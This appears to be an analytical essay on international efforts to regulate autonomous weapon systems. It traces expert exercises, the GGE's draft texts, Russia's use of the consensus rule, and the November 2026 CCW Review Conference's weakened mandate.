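Most participants tolerated using the basic version against tanks where there were no civilians. A tank remains a military object for the whole two hours, so the commander's judgement at launch is unlikely to go out of date. They disagreed about trucks. More than half thought nobody should ever design or use AWS to attack objects that are military only because of how they are used. The rest would allow it in some circumstances, under strict limits.

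About half of the group also regarded machine learning for target recognition as unacceptable in itself, despite its better accuracy, because users could not understand it well enough to anticipate its effects. The other half would compensate by limiting the weapon to a smaller area and a shorter search. The group was similarly split over whether tracing responsibility requires explainable software. The United States had argued at the GGE that IHL does not require such tracing at all. The group came closest to agreeing on a prohibition of weapons that keep learning to recognise targets after activation.

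The exercise varied how predictable the target, the surroundings and the software were, and combinations of these mattered more than any single one. Most participants considered a use problematic or impermissible once more than one of the three was unpredictable. By that measure, the basic Alpha-100 in an empty combat zone has no unpredictable element, while the truck-hunting version on a road that civilians may use has all three. Bruun suggests that states write limits on combinations, as the CCW did when it prohibited air-delivered incendiary weapons against military targets within concentrations of civilians.

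She proposes building both tiers around "human agency", meaning users' ability to reasonably anticipate and control what the weapon does. Under the first tier, states would ban weapons and uses that undermine this ability in all circumstances. The second tier would set out what people must know and do to preserve it, including how the weapon performs, how civilians move around the area and who is responsible for what. Participants found it easier to agree on these duties than on bans.

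The idea develops the 2020 requirement of reasonable certainty about a weapon's effects, and it gives the first tier a test that does not depend on "full" autonomy. But the word "reasonably" is open to dispute. Bruun recorded that half the participants thought a user could reasonably anticipate how a machine-learning system would behave, and half did not. Most participants were specialists in IHL, and Bruun acknowledges that they did little to examine ethical objections, which often led to stricter limits.

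### The GGE's draft text

By 2026 the GGE had a draft that followed the two-tier structure. The version that delegates debated in March, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), prohibits the use of what the group calls "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS) if they are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or are otherwise incapable of lawful use. It also prohibits using them "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL".

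These prohibitions avoid the puzzle about full autonomy because they are based on effects and lawful use. The rule on anticipating effects depends on the circumstances, so the same weapon might be allowed in a desert but prohibited in a town. This is close to the 2020 report's requirement of reasonable certainty in the specific place of use. Much of the rest restates existing law.

For permitted uses, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that LAWS and their effects comply with international law. The chair had moved this phrase from the part on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to LAWS, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The phrase does not settle the dispute over whether the law requires human judgement for its own sake or only lawful results, because a government that cares only about results can accept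 control as a means to them.

The practical measures overlap heavily with those of 2020:

| Control measures in the 2020 report | Draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Limits on the weapon's targets, search area, time and force, with a fail-safe | Limits on types of target, area, duration and number of engagements; timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism |
| Use only where there are no civilians, or exclusion zones, barriers and warnings | A defined perimeter and "military objects" only; no mention of clearing or warning civilians |
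| Supervision, and the ability to intervene during use | A responsible chain of command and a human assessment of legal obligations; no general duty to supervise |

Because of the "and/or", a radar-hunting weapon whose link the enemy has jammed could still satisfy that measure if it destroys itself when its time limit expires. The 2020 report called for closer supervision of weapons aimed at people than of those aimed at objects, but the draft makes no such distinction.

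Under the draft, states should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. Bruun's participants had come closest to agreeing on a ban for weapons that can do this. The draft uses "should" for all the practical measures, but "It is prohibited" for the prohibitions. The weaker wording is a problem if regulation is to rely mainly on the second tier.

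A new draft followed in July. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the draft's requirement that the weapons' operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch had protested in January after the December draft dropped similar wording. The July draft put traceability back among the requirements, one of the two places where Boulanin and Bo wanted it.

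The July version no longer restricted targets, and the ICRC wanted the restriction restored with the wording "military objectives by nature". The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. It also proposed adding a ban on weapons that target people, which the July text lacked.

The human-control paragraph changed again during the final session. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch asked states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control" (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). According to a UN transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

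The GGE adopted its report on 4 September. Løvold calls it "heavily watered-down", and according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, phrases on human control and protection are missing from it. The December and July drafts are therefore better evidence of what delegates were prepared to discuss than of what every state accepted.

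## Prospects for a binding instrument, 2022 to November 2026

Even if states agree on what rules for autonomous weapons should contain, they may not agree to be bound by them. In his section of the SIPRI Yearbook 2023, Boulanin wrote that the underlying question since 2013 had been whether these weapons call for new, legally binding regulation, and that states still disagreed. Support for the two-tier approach grew in 2022, but under the consensus rule a few opponents could keep it out of the GGE's report.

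### The dispute over legal form

Five of the ten proposals before the GGE in 2022 expressly called for a binding instrument. The United States and its five co-sponsors (Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea) thought it was too early to decide. The head of the American delegation said several times that "form should follow function", meaning that states should first agree on which limits were needed. Those who wanted a treaty replied that one function of the CCW is to keep codifying IHL, so the GGE should aim for binding rules.

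The American argument has some force, because a government can hardly promise to accept a duty before it knows what the duty is. However, a state that doesn't want a treaty can put off the question of legal form for as long as the content remains unsettled, and in a body that decides by consensus, a single state can keep it unsettled.

### What the consensus rule did in 2021 and 2022

Many delegations had hoped that the CCW's December 2021 review conference would adopt a political commitment on autonomous weapons, which is much less than a treaty. The conference did little more than renew the GGE's mandate. Boulanin attributes much of this failure to Russia, India, Cuba and a few other states, which opposed most of the group's draft report. Sixteen states then issued a joint statement condemning the abuse of consensus. Boulanin read the statement as aimed at Russia, although it did not name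 the country.

The GGE next met in March 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia wanted to postpone the session, arguing among other things that sanctions had prevented some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. Two days into the five-day session, delegates were still debating whether and how to hold it. The chair then made the meeting informal, which freed it from the usual rules of procedure and allowed delegates to discuss the written proposals.

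The July session was formal again, and Russia spent much of it raising procedural points, often about civil society's participation. Cuba and India sometimes joined in. The GGE adopted a report only after removing most of its substance, leaving a recommendation to "intensify" consideration of the proposals in 2023.

Boulanin reported that many states and observers saw Russia's conduct as a politically motivated refusal to let the CCW achieve anything of substance on AWS. Treaty negotiators can offer exceptions or softer wording to a government that objects to particular rules, but these don't help if it objects to any result at all.

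### Other forums in view in 2022

Chile, Mexico and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had concluded that the CCW would not produce a ban and that states would have to develop one elsewhere. France, India and the United States still considered it the best forum. Boulanin did not take a side, but he pointed to two events outside the CCW in October 2022. The UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on new military technologies, and Austria delivered a statement on AWS on behalf of 70 states at the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament.

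The United States was among the 70. Boulanin took this as a sign that even major military powers were willing to develop specific norms on AWS, which he called "an important prerequisite" for a formal process outside the CCW. He did not predict whether such a process would begin or whether states would conclude a treaty.

American support for the statement did not necessarily mean support for a treaty. The statement referred to regulating these weapons "where appropriate and necessary", including through "internationally agreed rules and limits", as quoted in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025). States can agree on such rules without making them binding. Boulanin also noted that the statement expressly did not aim to start a process outside the CCW.

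Alexander Blanchard and Goussac, who both work at SIPRI, thank Boulanin for his support, but the findings are their own. Boulanin's recent work includes *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on how armed forces buy AI. Governments can regulate these purchases themselves without waiting for the CCW.

### The 2023 mandate and the Secretary-General's deadline

In November 2023 the CCW's member states gave the GGE until the end of 2026 to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus. They did not decide whether the instrument would be a treaty. The following month the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AWS, which asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect states' views.

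Guterres reported in 2024 that "time is running out" and repeated his call for states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026. He wanted it to prohibit autonomous weapon systems that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and to regulate all others.

The General Assembly held informal consultations in New York in May 2025, but described them as support for the GGE. Blanchard and Goussac interviewed officials from every UN regional group and heard that this limited role was deliberate. Some states, mostly Western, accept only the CCW as a forum for AWS, and supporters of a treaty did not want to lose them. The interviewees disagreed on much else but agreed that nobody should choose a new path before the GGE's mandate ended.

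Few of them expected a treaty soon, given the consensus rule and the state of relations between the major powers. Some thought a treaty would take another decade to negotiate and adopt. Others believed that only a conspicuous humanitarian disaster would move governments, as Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 had helped bring about the 2008 treaty banning them. That precedent may not apply well to autonomous weapons, because unexploded cluster munitions stay in the ground and can be identified, while a strike by an autonomous weapon may look just like one by a remotely controlled weapon. Without good records, people might never learn that a machine had selected the target.

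By September 2025, 39 parties to the CCW and three observer states considered the GGE's draft a sufficient basis for completing its mandate. A year later, on the last day of the final session, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the two countries' opposition had put agreement in doubt. The GGE adopted a weakened report that day, which went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference.

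### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on AWS. On the opening day, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the US and Russia seemed likely to resist binding rules. According to Inter Press Service's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026), Guterres urged delegates in a video message to move towards a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

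Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The most detailed account of the rest of the week comes from Løvold, who writes a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. He reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states would have set a deadline of one year. The proposal then changed as follows:

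| Time | Main wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
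| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The majority had given up its demand for a binding protocol before the last two changes. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", the phrase Guterres had used. Its head of delegation reportedly insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. If so, no compromise on content would have been enough, which fits the explanation of Russia's conduct that Boulanin recorded in 2022. However, the meetings were closed, and Løvold presents the Russian objections as reported.

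The final American position is less clear. Løvold writes that the United States and Russia both weakened the text, but he attributes the final objections to Russia alone. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) also named only Russia among the countries stalling on Friday. The United States may have been willing to accept "negotiate" once the text no longer promised a treaty, or it may not have needed to object.

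ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference ended on Saturday, 21 November, with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. States did not commit to binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the watered-down result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and noted that the legal force of any future measures was undecided.

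Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though she conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

Nakamitsu's view has some merit. The new mandate is for an instrument itself, rather than only elements of one as in 2023, and states could still adopt the result as a binding protocol. But the mandate no longer commits states to any prohibitions or restrictions. Any state can block the instrument's content and, later, a decision to make it binding. States missed Guterres's 2026 deadline, whether it was for concluding a treaty, as he had wanted, or for launching negotiations, as ABC News describes it.

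The outcome fit Boulanin's account of the consensus rule better than his hopeful reading of the 2022 statement. A majority favoured binding rules but could not get even the word "negotiate" into the decision, and the United States, whose support for the 2022 statement had seemed promising, helped weaken the text.

Blanchard and Goussac argued in 2025 that the debate only appears to be a choice for or against a treaty, because governments also consider factors such as timing, legitimacy and breadth of support. They blamed the lack of progress on weak political will and leadership, since states already had a good deal of common ground. The outcome of the November conference partly supports their argument. Most states agreed on a forum and a direction, and delegates tried several compromises between a treaty and a voluntary text. But the compromises failed over whether to negotiate at all, so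 Russia, at least, seems to have treated the question as a choice for or against a treaty.

### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now work outside the CCW. The usual argument for staying is that the CCW keeps China, India, Russia and the United States in the talks. Many of the officials Blanchard and Goussac interviewed considered the support of such states essential, because a rule on AWS can have little effect unless it restrains the countries that build and use them. They also valued the GGE's expertise, and some thought its discussions had already influenced national policies on developing and using AWS.

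Others warned against giving a few military powers so much influence over the law of armed conflict, particularly those with a poor record of complying with it. Participation also does not ensure that a state will accept limits. Russia has taken part in the talks for years without agreeing to any binding rule on these weapons.

The General Assembly includes nearly every state and can decide by majority vote, so Russia alone could not block negotiations there. Its discussions have also covered human rights, the spread of AWS and unintended escalation, which fall largely outside the GGE's focus on IHL. But some officials doubted the value of majority votes, which they thought could give a false impression of global agreement. Blanchard and Goussac were also unsure whether a process in New York would continue the GGE's work or have a purpose of its own.

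States could also negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Most of the officials saw this as a last resort that would carry less legitimacy and might fail to attract the states that matter most. A few favoured the approach behind the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, in which like-minded states went ahead without the nuclear powers. Critics thought that process had moved too fast and left many governments feeling that the treaty did not serve their interests.

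A treaty can influence states that were reluctant at first. Britain's decision to support the draft cluster munitions convention helped persuade other countries that held stockpiles. More recently, however, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine have moved to leave the mine ban, citing threats to their security. Governments that feel threatened enough to take back a weapon they had renounced are unlikely to renounce a new one that their enemies are developing.

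Neither path seems likely to restrain Russia or the United States soon, since they can veto a treaty inside the CCW and decline to join one made outside it. The choice matters more for other countries. Dozens already have automatic air defences, and some without large arms industries have bought loitering weapons. A treaty among willing states could bind many of these countries and give manufacturers a reason to build weapons that meet its standards. It would offer civilians much less protection in a war between countries that had not joined.

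Blanchard and Goussac advise any state that wants an instrument, in any forum, to build on the GGE's draft, which they regard as the best record of what governments think. States that take the draft to another forum could start from one of the fuller versions from before the final session.

States could also work in both forums at once, or settle for something short of a treaty in the meantime. Blanchard and Goussac discuss a political declaration, a manual on how IHL applies to AWS, and a standing group of experts. The officials generally thought that declarations could influence behaviour and prepare the way for binding law. Some warned that governments tend to treat declarations as the final step, and the instrument due by 2028 might itself be only a declaration.

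The new mandate may also discourage states from trying other routes. Until 2026, many of them held back in New York because they did not want to prejudge the outcome in Geneva. That reason would have lapsed when the GGE's old mandate expired, but now any government that prefers to wait can keep giving it until 2028.
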